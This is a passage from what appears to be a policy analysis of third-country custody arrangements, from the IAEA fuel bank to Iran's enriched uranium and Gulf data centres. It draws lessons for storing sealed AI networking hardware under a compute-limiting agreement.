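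Kazakhstan is landlocked. Rauf writes that its nuclear exports depend on Russia for land transport and that the nearest seaport, St Petersburg, is several thousand kilometres away by rail. Without Russia's permission, the IAEA might have been unable to deliver any of the 90 tonnes of fuel it owned.

In June 2015 the IAEA signed a transit agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. Rosatom must ensure the uranium passes through safely and on time, and Russia may not tax or interfere with it. The agency still needed a commercial contract for the transport, which it signed with the Russian company Tenex in September 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. The IAEA signed a similar transit agreement with China in April 2017, according to Al Bayan.

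Having two routes gives each neighbour less power to block a delivery. If Russia closed the line to St Petersburg, the cylinders could go east through China, though they would arrive later. If both countries refused transit, the IAEA would have to negotiate a new route with other countries while its customer waited.

The Russian transit agreement is tied to the host agreement, which is a weakness. According to FAOLEX, a UN database of laws, the *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation and the International Atomic Energy Agency* has no end date, but it could take effect only once the host agreement was in force, and the IAEA must notify Russia immediately if the host agreement ends or is suspended. That is when the IAEA would most need the railway to get its uranium out. An agreement on sealed hardware should keep the transit rights in force until the store is empty.

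Kazakhstan would be an awkward host for American and Chinese gear, because one of the two main land routes crosses China. Networking gear could leave by air, but only with permission to cross a neighbour's airspace. A host with a seaport and an international airport on the coast would avoid both problems.

### Drawing on the bank

The IAEA describes the bank as a last resort and sets out what a state must do to use it. A country with one large reactor whose supplier stopped deliveries in a political dispute would need a third of the bank's stock, or 20 cylinders.

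1. **It shows that it has no other source.** Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the supply, and the country must have failed to find fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means.
2. **It meets the safeguards conditions.** It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. In its latest yearly report, the IAEA must have concluded that the country diverted none of its declared material. The Board must have no open question about its safeguards.
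3. **The Director General decides.** He applies criteria that the Board set in advance, and keeps the Board informed.
4. **The country signs and pays.** It accepts limits on the use of the uranium and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
5. **The uranium leaves.** The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders, which go by train to a factory that can turn the contents into fuel.

The first step may be the hardest to judge. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2009), the Director General probably could not determine why a supply had failed, because the IAEA does not know the terms of commercial fuel contracts. The supplier and customer could dispute whether the cause was an unpaid bill or politics. NTI sees the Director General as a neutral third party, but notes that states the IAEA has criticised, such as Iran, may disagree. A custodian of sealed hardware would face a harder question, since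 it would have to decide whether a great power had secretly trained a forbidden model.

The IAEA's description gives no delivery time. The host agreement implies a minimum in some cases, because the agency must give Kazakhstan at least 90 days' notice of any property it plans to export and at least 30 days' notice of the route. The 90-day requirement might not apply if the customer takes ownership at the plant, an arrangement Rauf recommended to limit the IAEA's liability. Fuel fabrication would add more time. Most reactors run for a year or more between refuellings, so a delay of a few months need not shut one down.

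No state has tested the procedure. *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (The Astana Times, August 2024) reported that nobody had asked for uranium since the bank opened, and Вологодская still reported 60 cylinders there in January 2026. The bank can be useful as insurance even if no state draws on it, but it remains unclear whether Kazakhstan would issue the permits promptly, or whether Russia would let a train through to a country it was in a dispute with.

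Supplier countries nearly gained another way to block a delivery. Some wanted the IAEA to get their consent before passing on uranium that came from them. The agency's staff objected that a reserve with such conditions, known as "flags", could not guarantee supply, and Rauf urged the agency to buy only from sources that would not insist on them. Export controls could attach similar conditions to networking gear. If a Chinese company's switches contained American chips, American re-export rules might apply when the switches left the host country. The United States could then block their return without a vote in the custodian's council, unless it had waived those rules in the treaty.

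### Reserves in Russia and the United States

Russia set up its own reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, in 2010. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) contains Russia's agreement with the IAEA and an analysis by Anton Khlopkov, a Russian nuclear policy specialist. The reserve holds 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound in which LEU is stored. The stock was worth about $300 million in early 2011. Russia owns and stores it and pays for its upkeep, while IAEA inspectors monitor it.

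When the Director General notifies Russia, it must deliver the requested amount to the IAEA in St Petersburg and issue the licences in time. The agency owns the uranium only briefly at the port before passing it to the customer, who pays the market price. Neither Russia nor the Board has a vote on the request. Khlopkov calls this a key part of the guarantee, because the Board may include the states that cut off the customer's supply.

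The American Assured Fuel Supply dates from 2011. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Notice of Availability* (2011) describes it as a backup for American and foreign users, though foreign users must obtain the fuel through American companies or individuals. The United States decides whether to release the fuel, and the IAEA has no role.

| Reserve | Owner before release | Location | Who decides on release | Who could still block delivery |
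|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank | IAEA | Kazakhstan | Director General | Kazakhstan, or Russia and China together |
| Angarsk | Russia | Russia | Director General | Russia |
| American reserve | United States | United States | United States | United States |

A country that had fallen out with Russia could ask the Director General for fuel from Angarsk, but it would still depend on a Russian licence and a Russian train. The agreement provides for consultations if Russia stalls, but not for arbitration, and either side can end it with a year's notice. The IAEA's right to order a release is therefore worth more in Kazakhstan, where the agency owns the uranium and can demand arbitration.

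For sealed gear, the Angarsk model would mean national custody with an outside release authority. Russia could break its promise to supply fuel by leaving a licence unsigned, and inspectors at the store would see nothing wrong, whereas an owner that had promised to leave its switches in storage would have to cut seals and load trucks, which inspectors could see at once. Outside inspection is therefore better at catching an owner that takes gear out early than a host that is slow to give it back.

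Under the American model, a state would store its rival's hardware and decide when to return it. Neither the United States nor China would let the other do this.

The Angarsk reserve met resistance even though it restricted no country. The Board approved the agreement by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. Khlopkov explains that many developing countries saw such schemes as attempts to limit their right to develop nuclear energy. Sealed storage would restrict its participants by design, so it would probably meet stronger opposition.

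### From supplying buyers to restraining owners

The bank is meant to supply uranium to a customer, whereas a gear store would keep switches from the states that own them. The clauses that protect the stock from outsiders would still work with small changes, including those on legal immunity, the host's duty to guard the perimeter, the right of international staff to enter, and seals and monitoring equipment. The requirement that the host give a year's notice before ending the arrangement would also carry over.

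The clause on movement would have to be reversed for sealed AI hardware. Kazakhstan may not obstruct the IAEA when it moves its property, beyond applying safety rules and notice periods. A state hosting AI hardware would have to stop every shipment that lacked a valid release order, even if the owner's officials arrived with proof of title. The 90-day notice would become a safeguard if the custodian sent it to every party, because the owner's rival could then object before anything left. An emergency return would need a much shorter notice period.

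The gear store would also need a different payment rule. A customer of the fuel bank pays for new uranium to restore the stock. If an owner could take back its old switches and pay for new ones to restock the gear store, it could run its cluster while the inventory looked complete. The one-for-one exchange of broken parts would avoid this.

The safeguards conditions are harder to adapt. A state cannot draw on the bank while the Board is considering a question about its safeguards. If the same rule applied to sealed hardware, a cheating state could delay the release of an honest rival's hardware just by accusing the rival of a violation. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require a finding of violation before a release could be denied, and set a deadline for reaching that finding.

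Angarsk's standard of proof has the opposite weakness. According to Khlopkov, the IAEA would consider a claim of disrupted supply if the evidence supported it on its face and nothing clearly contradicted it. This favours the applicant, which is sensible when a mistake gives a country some reactor fuel it could have bought elsewhere. With sealed AI hardware, a mistake would restart a large training cluster. A stricter standard would protect the cap, but an honest state would wait longer for help against a rival that had hidden the evidence well.

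Finally, the agreement would need a rule for when the custodian does not decide in time. At the fuel bank, if the Director General does nothing, the uranium stays where it is and the customer goes without it. Keeping AI hardware sealed by default would favour a party cheating with a secret cluster, while automatically returning the accuser's hardware would reward false accusations. Returning everyone's hardware at the same time would give neither side a head start, but one unresolved accusation would then be enough to end the halt.

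## The record of third-country custody

Kazakhstan gains nothing by keeping the fuel bank's uranium, and no rival power has tried to stop a delivery. Iran's enriched uranium is a harder test of custody abroad, because the United States wants it out of Iran's reach and Iran wants to be sure of getting it back if a deal fails. Since 2009 governments have considered Russia, Turkey, Kazakhstan and the United States as places to send it.

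### A year without fuel or uranium

Tehran has a small research reactor, supplied by the United States in 1967, that makes medical isotopes. It runs on uranium enriched to just under 20%. By 2009 its fuel was running low, and Iran, which was then enriching only to about 3.5%, asked the IAEA to help it buy more.

In October 2009 the United States, Russia, France and the IAEA worked out a fuel exchange for Iran. Iran would send 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium to Russia in one shipment before the end of the year. Russia would enrich it further, France would turn it into fuel, and Iran would receive about 120 kg of fuel roughly a year later. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 1,760 kg of low-enriched uranium at the time, so it would have given up about two-thirds of its stock. The remaining 560 kg would have been too little for a bomb, even after further enrichment.

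For that year Iran would have had neither the uranium nor the fuel. Its leaders also remembered that Iran had bought a share in a French enrichment plant in the 1970s, and that France did not deliver the uranium after the 1979 revolution. Iranian negotiators therefore asked for a simultaneous exchange on Iranian soil, and offered to exchange a first batch of 400 kg on the island of Kish. This would have protected Iran, but the other powers wanted most of the uranium to leave at once, because the original offer was meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time.

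Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested in November that Turkey hold the uranium until the fuel arrived. Iran turned this down, and in February 2010 it began enriching to nearly 20% itself.

### The Tehran Declaration

Three months later Iran accepted Turkey after all. In the Tehran Declaration of 17 May 2010, the foreign ministers of Iran, Turkey and Brazil agreed on these terms:

- Iran would deposit 1,200 kg of LEU in Turkey within a month, once the other powers had committed themselves to the exchange.
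- The uranium would remain Iran's property, and both Iran and the IAEA could station observers at the store.
- The United States, Russia, France and the IAEA would deliver 120 kg of reactor fuel within a year.
- If the others did not respect the terms, Turkey would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request.

The last term gave Iran what the 2009 offer had lacked, but the declaration did not say who would decide whether somebody had broken the terms. If France had delivered the fuel two weeks late, Iran could have asked for its uranium back, and Turkey had promised to return it unconditionally. A rival would have to read the clause as giving Iran a right to recall the uranium. In an agreement on networking gear, the same wording would let an owner get its gear back and restart its cluster by complaining that an inspection report was late.

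The other powers did not take up the offer. Iran had kept enriching, and by May 2010 the IAEA put its stock at about 2,430 kg. The same 1,200 kg was now only about half of that, and the rest was roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further. Iran also announced that it would go on enriching to 20%, although the exchange was supposed to make that unnecessary. The day after the declaration, the United States said it had agreed on a draft sanctions resolution with the other permanent members of the Security Council. The Council adopted it on 9 June, with Turkey and Brazil voting against.

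The dispute was mainly over how much uranium Iran would keep and whether it would stop making more. The choice of Turkey as custodian was probably not the main obstacle. In April President Barack Obama had written to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, that keeping the uranium in Turkey until the fuel arrived was a possible compromise. As a NATO member that traded heavily with Iran, Turkey had ties to both sides. Its vote against the sanctions may have made Washington less willing to accept it as a custodian afterwards.

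A fixed quantity lost much of its value in seven months, and it would lose value faster with AI hardware. If a country's installed computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, gear that served two-thirds of its accelerators in October would serve about 30% of them the following May. Negotiators would do better to require a share of each owner's gear, or to cap what it may keep, than to fix the number of switches it must hand over.

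### Eleven tonnes to Russia

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to reduce its stockpile of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg. On 28 December 2015, a ship left Iran for Russia carrying about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium, nearly all that Iran had. Iran received natural uranium in return, some of it from Kazakhstan, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster.

The United States welcomed this shipment, though it would reject Russia as a custodian ten years later. Relations between the two countries were better in 2015 than in 2026, although Russia had already annexed Crimea. The terms also made Russia easier to trust, because it took the uranium for good and nobody had to predict what it would do if the deal collapsed. Iran had been paid and did not depend on Russia's goodwill.

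When the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran therefore had no uranium in Russia to reclaim and had to make more. It passed the 300 kg limit in July 2019, and by May 2025 the IAEA estimated its total enriched stock at about 9.2 tonnes, some of it enriched much further than anything Iran had shipped. The sale had given the other parties several years' delay, mostly because Iran observed the limit for three and a half of those years.

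An AI agreement could use a similar exchange. An owner could sell its fast switches to a country with many ordinary data centres and keep the money, so no custodian would have to judge a later request for their return. If the agreement failed, the owner would buy new switches. This would protect the owner from a disloyal custodian but make it depend on suppliers, who might be in the rival's territory or under the rival's export controls.

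### Heavy water in Oman

The 2015 deal also capped Iran's stock of heavy water at 130 tonnes until Iran had rebuilt a reactor at Arak. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors are well suited to producing plutonium. The deal's technical annex required Iran to offer any excess on the international market and deliver it to a buyer.

Iran slightly exceeded its 130-tonne cap on heavy water twice in 2016. In November it shipped 11 tonnes to Oman without having found a buyer. The IAEA's next report put Iran's stock below the cap, because the agency counted only the heavy water in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security objected that Iran still owned and controlled the heavy water in Oman, so it should count towards the cap. In the institute's view, the IAEA's method let Iran make as much heavy water as it liked and store the excess nearby.

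The annex supports the critics to some extent, because heavy water stored in a warehouse has not gone to a buyer. But Iran had offered it for sale and could hardly force anyone to take it. Iran and its partners also had reason to avoid a crisis over a few tonnes of heavy water, which was useless for plutonium production without a working reactor. The United States had bought 32 tonnes earlier in 2016.

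The dispute ended because American policy changed. On 3 May 2019 the Trump administration announced that it would no longer permit the storage of excess heavy water for Iran, and that it must not remain available to Iran in any form. Anyone who stored it risked sanctions. Five days later Iran said that it would stop observing the cap. Oman had broken no promise to either side, but the United States could use the threat of sanctions to make it stop storing Iran's heavy water.

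A cap on the networking gear a state may hold should therefore cover all the gear it owns or can recall, wherever it is kept. Otherwise the state could keep a spare network in a friendly port. The parties should also promise not to sanction a custodian of this gear for doing its job. Such a promise would be hard to enforce against the United States, but breaking it would at least be a recognised violation.

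### The uranium after the strikes

Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for ten after a little more enrichment.

Inspectors have not seen the uranium since. At an IAEA Board meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The agency had made only one set of inspections in the previous quarter, at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The day before the meeting, Iran had argued in a statement to member states that the United States would learn whatever inspectors found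 and might use it for further attacks.

Iran's objection has some force, because an inspector who confirms that a store is full also shows a rival that it is worth bombing. A store abroad would reduce this danger, since the rival would have to attack a country outside the dispute. But Iran's refusal makes any transfer harder to verify. If 380 kg arrived in another country, nobody could tell whether the missing 60.9 kg was under rubble or in a hidden store. Inspectors should therefore count and seal networking gear before the parties argue about where to send it.

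A new war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026, and Iran's enriched uranium became one of the main subjects of the talks to end it. In April President Donald Trump claimed that the United States would get the uranium. TAG24's *Iran denies Trump's claim that enriched uranium will be "transferred" to the US* reported the Iranian foreign ministry's answer that it would not go "anywhere". It also mentions a plan, disclosed by Axios, to release $20 billion in frozen Iranian funds in return for the uranium.

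Russia had offered to take the uranium. The Kremlin's spokesman said in April that Washington had declined the offer, according to the Russian site Life.ru. On 27 May Trump told reporters he would not be "comfortable" with either Russia or China as custodian, RFE/RL reported.

Kazakhstan then became the leading alternative. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told the Financial Times that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, personally supported the idea, according to Kurdistan24's *IAEA Chief Reveals Kazakhstan's Willingness to Take Iran's Nuclear Stockpile*. The official offer was more cautious. On 1 June a Kazakh foreign ministry spokesman said that Kazakhstan and several other countries were ready to give technical assistance if all the parties involved first reached the necessary agreements.

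The offer also had opponents at home. Residents of Oskemen, where the fuel bank stands, had worried even about storing LEU. Daulet Asanov, an environmental scientist there, told RFE/RL that other states or organisations might take an interest in the Iranian uranium and that drones could destroy the site. Sealed switches would not pose a poisoning risk, but a host would still have to consider whether storing them made it a target. In late November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack American companies' data centres under construction in the region if the United States restarted the war, according to CNN's *Iran's top security official vows to inflict 'economic crisis' if US restarts conflict*.

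In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that named no foreign custodian for Iran's enriched uranium. Paragraph 8 of the English text, reproduced in News Central Asia's *Iran and USA sign MoU to end the war* (2026), leaves the uranium's fate to a mechanism to be agreed later, with dilution on site under IAEA supervision as the minimum. Iran's version, which Sio translates in *FACTBOX* (2026), sets the same minimum.

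Diluting Iran's enriched uranium would avoid the question of who should hold it. Mixing the 440.9 kg enriched to 60% with natural uranium to bring it down to 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 deal, would yield about 8.8 tonnes of reactor-grade material. Iran would keep all its uranium on its own soil, but would need working centrifuges and time to enrich it to 60% again.

Networking gear cannot be thinned out in this way. The closest equivalent would be for an owner to exchange fast switches for the same total value of slower ones that ordinary data centres could use. The owner would then not have to trust a custodian, and a rival would not have to fear a sudden release of sealed hardware. But enough slower switches can still connect a training cluster, so the exchange would restrain training less than having no switches would.

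The memorandum failed within weeks. Iran fired on tankers it said were breaching the agreement, and the United States reimposed its naval blockade. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later said fighting had resumed 15 days after the ceasefire, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. The parties never agreed on a mechanism for handling the uranium, so the dilution plan remains untested.

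Iran's public position then hardened. On 20 October, Rezaei said the uranium belonged to the Islamic Republic and was for use only inside the country (Sputnik, *Head of Iran's Security Council Says Enriched Nuclear Materials Will Not Leave Country*, 2026). Sputnik also reported that the foreign ministry said on 2 November it was not discussing removal to third countries. A week later, the ministry ruled out a transfer (Press TV, *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran's agenda*, 2026).

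Russia's ambassador in Tehran said the same day that his country's offer still stood, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT. Rezaei declined it on 11 November. He said in an interview reported in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of enriched material and had told Moscow so. He added that Iran would use the material for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to the Azerbaijani site Vesti.az.

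These statements were made during negotiations, many through state media, and a government may refuse in public what it would accept for a good enough offer. Vesti.az also relayed an Al Arabiya report, based on unnamed sources, that the two sides might reach a preliminary agreement on lower enrichment and that Iran had accepted a level of 3.67%. Araghchi also told an Iranian newspaper on 21 November that he believed "a formula can be found", as JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile* reported, but he again ruled out sending the stock abroad. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stock, according to Hindustan Times.

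The order of steps was also in dispute. Araghchi described an Iranian plan under which the United States would fulfil its commitments first, then Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and talks on a final agreement would begin. Iran had shortened the plan from seven days to two, according to Tehran Times' *Araghchi*. This reduces the time during which one side has performed and the other has not. In the 2009 exchange, that period would have been a year, and Iran would have borne all the risk.

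The talks were still stalled at the end of November. Rezaei told CNN that he had not answered a letter from Vice President JD Vance, who had signed the June agreement, because Trump had disregarded Vance's signature and a new promise from Vance might be worth no more. Almost no custodian could remove that doubt, because it concerned what Iran would receive for giving up the uranium.

### Whom both sides can trust

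Ali Vaez, who directs the Iran Project at the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told RFE/RL that Kazakhstan's nuclear experience might not be enough. He argued that Iran would need a custodian it trusted to return the stock if the United States broke its promises. "The only options for this purpose are Russia and China," he said, naming the two countries that Trump had rejected.

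Iran later refused Russia as a custodian, which went further than Vaez expected, although he did predict that Iran would prefer to dilute some of the uranium at home and would not ship all of it at once. By November, Iran apparently either trusted no custodian or valued the uranium too highly as leverage to give it up, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

The problem Vaez described would arise with almost any deposit between rivals. The owner wants a custodian that will return the stock, and its rival wants one that will keep it. An honest custodian could satisfy both if they agreed on when a return was due, but they disagree most about cases in which the owner says its rival broke the agreement first.

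Suppose a custodian receives 100 requests to return networking gear. In 80 of them the evidence is clear, and any honest custodian would decide correctly. In the other 20 the owner claims that its rival has cheated, and the rival denies it. A custodian friendly to the owner might grant 16 of these, and one friendly to the rival only four. The owner would get 12 more releases from the friendlier custodian, all against the rival's wishes. A neutral custodian might grant ten, and both sides could reasonably fear the outcome.

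Replacing the custodian therefore moves the risk from one side to the other, but reducing doubtful cases from 20 to five would help both sides. Better monitoring could do that, as could precise rules, such as automatic release if a state expels inspectors. The Tehran Declaration had no such rule, so every complaint by Iran might have been a doubtful case.

Splitting the stock between two custodians would probably not satisfy both the owner and its rival. If Russia held half of the owner's switches and a friend of the rival held the other half, the owner could probably recover only Russia's half. That would still be far too many for the rival, because 96 of the 5,120 switches were enough for the two-week run in the earlier example. Storing the switches in one country and the transceivers in the other, as suggested earlier, would satisfy the rival but leave the owner dependent on the less friendly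 custodian.

The United States and China could each deposit AI hardware with the same custodian, an advantage that the talks with Iran lacked. In those talks, Iran would give up physical material, while the United States would mostly give up sanctions, which a president can restore with a signature. Under the simultaneous return considered earlier, a custodian that favoured China could not return China's hardware without also returning America's, so the owners would have less reason to care which side the custodian favoured. Each would still want its own inspectors at the store, in case the custodian secretly returned hardware to the other side.

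Releasing both states' deposits would not reassure a state that believed its rival had a hidden cluster. It would return the honest state's hardware, but it would also let the cheat add its sealed hardware to the hidden cluster. The honest state might still accept this, since it would otherwise stay disarmed.

### Gold, missiles and plutonium

No custodian has yet held Iran's uranium with a duty to return it, so evidence on whether owners get their property back has to come from other goods.

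**Venezuelan gold.** The Bank of England stores gold for many foreign central banks. In 2011 Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, ordered home about 160 tonnes from vaults abroad, and the last of it arrived in January 2012. In late 2018 his successor, Nicolás Maduro, tried to withdraw the gold still in London, about 31 tonnes worth nearly $2 billion by 2020. The Bank did not hand it over, and American officials reportedly lobbied Britain to keep it from him.

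In February 2019 Britain recognised an opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as Venezuela's interim president. Maduro and Guaidó each appointed a board for the Venezuelan central bank, and both claimed the right to give instructions about the gold. The Supreme Court ruled in December 2021 that British courts had to accept the British government's recognition of Guaidó. Judges rejected the remaining arguments from Maduro's board in 2022 and 2023. By then the opposition had dissolved Guaidó's interim government, and the gold was still in London nearly five years after Maduro first tried to withdraw it.

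The Bank of England kept Venezuela's gold because two groups said they were the owner, though the Bank never claimed the gold for itself. The British government's decision about whom to recognise determined which group the courts would hear. A host could use the same power against the owner of sealed hardware after a coup or a disputed election. An agreement could reduce this risk by naming the office that may request a release and by requiring the custodian to accept whichever government holds the owner's seat at the United Nations. Britain did not follow that test when it recognised Maduro's rival, since Maduro's government kept Venezuela's seat throughout.

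**Cypriot missiles.** In January 1997 the Republic of Cyprus ordered S-300 air defence missiles from Russia. Turkey, whose troops occupy the north of the island, threatened to attack the missiles if they arrived. Under pressure from Turkey, the United States and Britain, President Glafcos Clerides decided in December 1998 to send them to the Greek island of Crete.

Greece was Cyprus's closest ally and Turkey's rival, but Turkey could tolerate Greek custody because the missiles had a range of about 150 km and Crete is more than 500 km from Cyprus. Turkey did not need to trust Greece's promises as long as it could see that the missiles were still on Crete. Moving them to Cyprus would have required a sea voyage that Turkey could watch and perhaps stop.

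The missiles never went to Cyprus. Greece held them for years while Cyprus still owned them, and in 2007 Cyprus gave Greece the title in exchange for other weapons. Greece test-fired one of the missiles in 2013. Networking gear stored in a friendly country would be easier than missiles to bring home unnoticed, because it fits into ordinary cargo aircraft and looks like other commercial freight. Distance would therefore protect a rival less than it protected Turkey, unless inspectors stayed at the storage site.

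Japanese power companies sent spent reactor fuel to Britain and France for decades, where plants separated out the plutonium. At the end of 2023 Japan owned about 44.5 tonnes of plutonium, of which 21.7 tonnes were in Britain and 14.1 tonnes in France. Both countries acknowledge that the plutonium they hold for Japan belongs to Japan.

France has returned some of Japan's plutonium. In November 1992 the ship Akatsuki Maru left France with more than a tonne of it, escorted by an armed Japanese coastguard vessel. The ship reached Japan in January 1993, after protests by countries along possible routes. Japan also needed American consent, because much of the uranium used to produce the plutonium had come from the United States. France later returned more plutonium as mixed oxide fuel, a reactor fuel that combines plutonium and uranium.

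Britain has been a less useful custodian, though it has never refused a return. In 1999 the British state company BNFL admitted that its staff had falsified quality records for mixed oxide fuel it had shipped to Japan. The Japanese buyer would not use the fuel, and it went back to Britain in 2002. Britain's mixed oxide fuel plant closed in 2011, after the Fukushima accident shut down its main customers' reactors. Japan still owns the plutonium it keeps in Britain but can do little with it, because Britain no longer has a plant that can turn it into fuel.

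Switches don't have to be processed in a factory before they are returned, so an owner would be unlikely to wait decades for them. But the falsified records support the earlier concern about altered equipment. A Japanese company rejected fuel from a friendly country because it could no longer rely on the paperwork. An owner with similar doubts might have to test every returned switch, which could take longer than flying them back.

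The owners in these three cases failed to get their goods back because of a dispute over who represented the owner, a neighbour's military threat or the lack of a factory, not because a custodian simply stole them. Goods did return when the owner's government was undisputed and no powerful state objected, as with Chávez's gold and the shipments from France. Germany likewise brought home 674 tonnes of gold from New York and Paris between 2013 and 2017, three years ahead of schedule.

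These cases are too few to show how often custodians return what they hold. Disputes are also overrepresented, as broken seals are in the record of national custody, because gold that leaves a vault on time rarely makes the news. The successful returns mostly took place between allies, and the goods were not meant to enforce an agreement. None of these custodians handed an owner something that would have changed the balance between two great powers while one of them objected. A custodian of sealed networking gear would have to do that if an honest owner asked for its gear back and the rival denied having cheated. Before depositing their gear, both owners could ask the host to practise by returning a small batch over a staged objection, which would at least show whether its courts, customs officers and airports could meet the deadline.

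## Computing hardware already placed abroad

American companies already keep AI hardware in foreign countries, where the host's police and army are closer to it than America's are. The hardware is there to run and earn money, so a host would have different reasons to seize it than to seize gold in a vault. The largest projects are in the Persian Gulf.

### The terms in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Media reports cited in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* put the UAE's allowance at the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia AI chips a year. One fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies with data centres on the campus. The finished site could house up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips.

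Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42, which leads the project. He is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. A dispute between an American company and its landlord could therefore soon involve the Emirati state. In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres.

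Much less is public about the terms that would matter in a seizure. In 2025 Just Security listed several open questions, including what rights the US government would keep over the use of the chips, who could access the machines remotely and what penalties would follow a violation. Ownership was also unclear, since G42 might own the whole cluster and rent parts of it to American companies. In that case, a host that shut its tenants out would be breaking a lease, and an American company could not demand the chips back as its own property. Owners of sealed hardware would be in a stronger legal position if the agreement recorded their title to each device.

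No Gulf government is known to have seized American AI hardware, but the region has had little of it until now, so a Gulf host's behaviour at this scale is untested. The first 200 megawatts of the campus were almost finished in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. OpenAI, one of the main partners, had not signed a lease there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

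### Four risks, not yet ranked

*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) began a nine-month study of such projects at Brookings, an American think tank. It describes four risks, most of which take a different form at a sealed store.

| Risk | Running data centre, according to Brookings | Sealed store of networking gear |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Theft of chips or trained models, sabotage, covert access | Secret alteration of devices before their return |
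| Jurisdiction | Local law may force a company to disclose data or change its operations | A court or ministry may forbid export |
| Dependency | The host gains leverage because moving a data centre is costly | The host gains leverage because it holds nearly all the owner's gear |
| Physical vulnerability | Attacks on the building, or on its power and cooling | Attacks on the building |

The researchers leave the ranking of these risks and any recommendations to later papers. Their main evidence on physical attack is the Iranian strikes of March 2026. On dependency, they draw an analogy with Taiwan's role in chipmaking. They cite no case of a host taking over a data centre. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funds the project. Google has data centres abroad, but the researchers' concerns are unlikely to encourage it to build more.

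The usual way to limit dependency is to place only a modest share of the hardware abroad. CNAS (2025), another American think tank, recommended continued partnerships in the Gulf with safeguards to keep the United States ahead in computing power. This approach cannot work for a sealed store. In the earlier example, a state had to hand over more than 98% of its switches, so whoever held the store would hold almost all of them.

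### Damage and outages in the 2026 war

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Another drone came down near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported. AWS confirmed structural damage and loss of power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. The attack knocked out two of AWS's three "availability zones" in the UAE, which are groups of data centres meant to back each other up. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

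In April AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed a strike on an AWS building there, and Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's site after an Iranian attack (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). At the end of April, AWS expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*).

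The estimate was too optimistic. On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data and resources held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. Work on the other two UAE zones continued, and AWS promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, at least ten months after the first damage. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes AWS's updates. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere before the Bahrain region failed, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

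If a similar strike destroyed sealed gear, its owner might have to wait longer than the roughly five months that Gan's example allows. The comparison is rough, because AWS was repairing buildings in a war zone, while an owner of lost switches could have new ones delivered to its cluster at home. Sealed gear is also easier to protect. It needs no power or cooling, so an attacker has to hit the devices themselves, and waterproof crates would prevent the kind of water damage AWS suffered.

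The UAE's response to the strikes would suit a storage site for sealed hardware better than a data centre. Officials now expect to spread most of the campus over several sites and are considering underground halls, air defences and blast-resistant concrete, according to Reuters' sources. G42 maintained that work was going as planned. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, points out that splitting a cluster can reduce its training performance. Crated switches are not in use, so they could be stored in several separate tunnels without this loss.

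Secrecy did little to protect the Abu Dhabi campus. Its location had not been public, but in April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the campus. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already been attacked. A custodian should therefore assume that attackers know where the hardware is stored, and should keep it away from military bases.

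### What the United States could cut off

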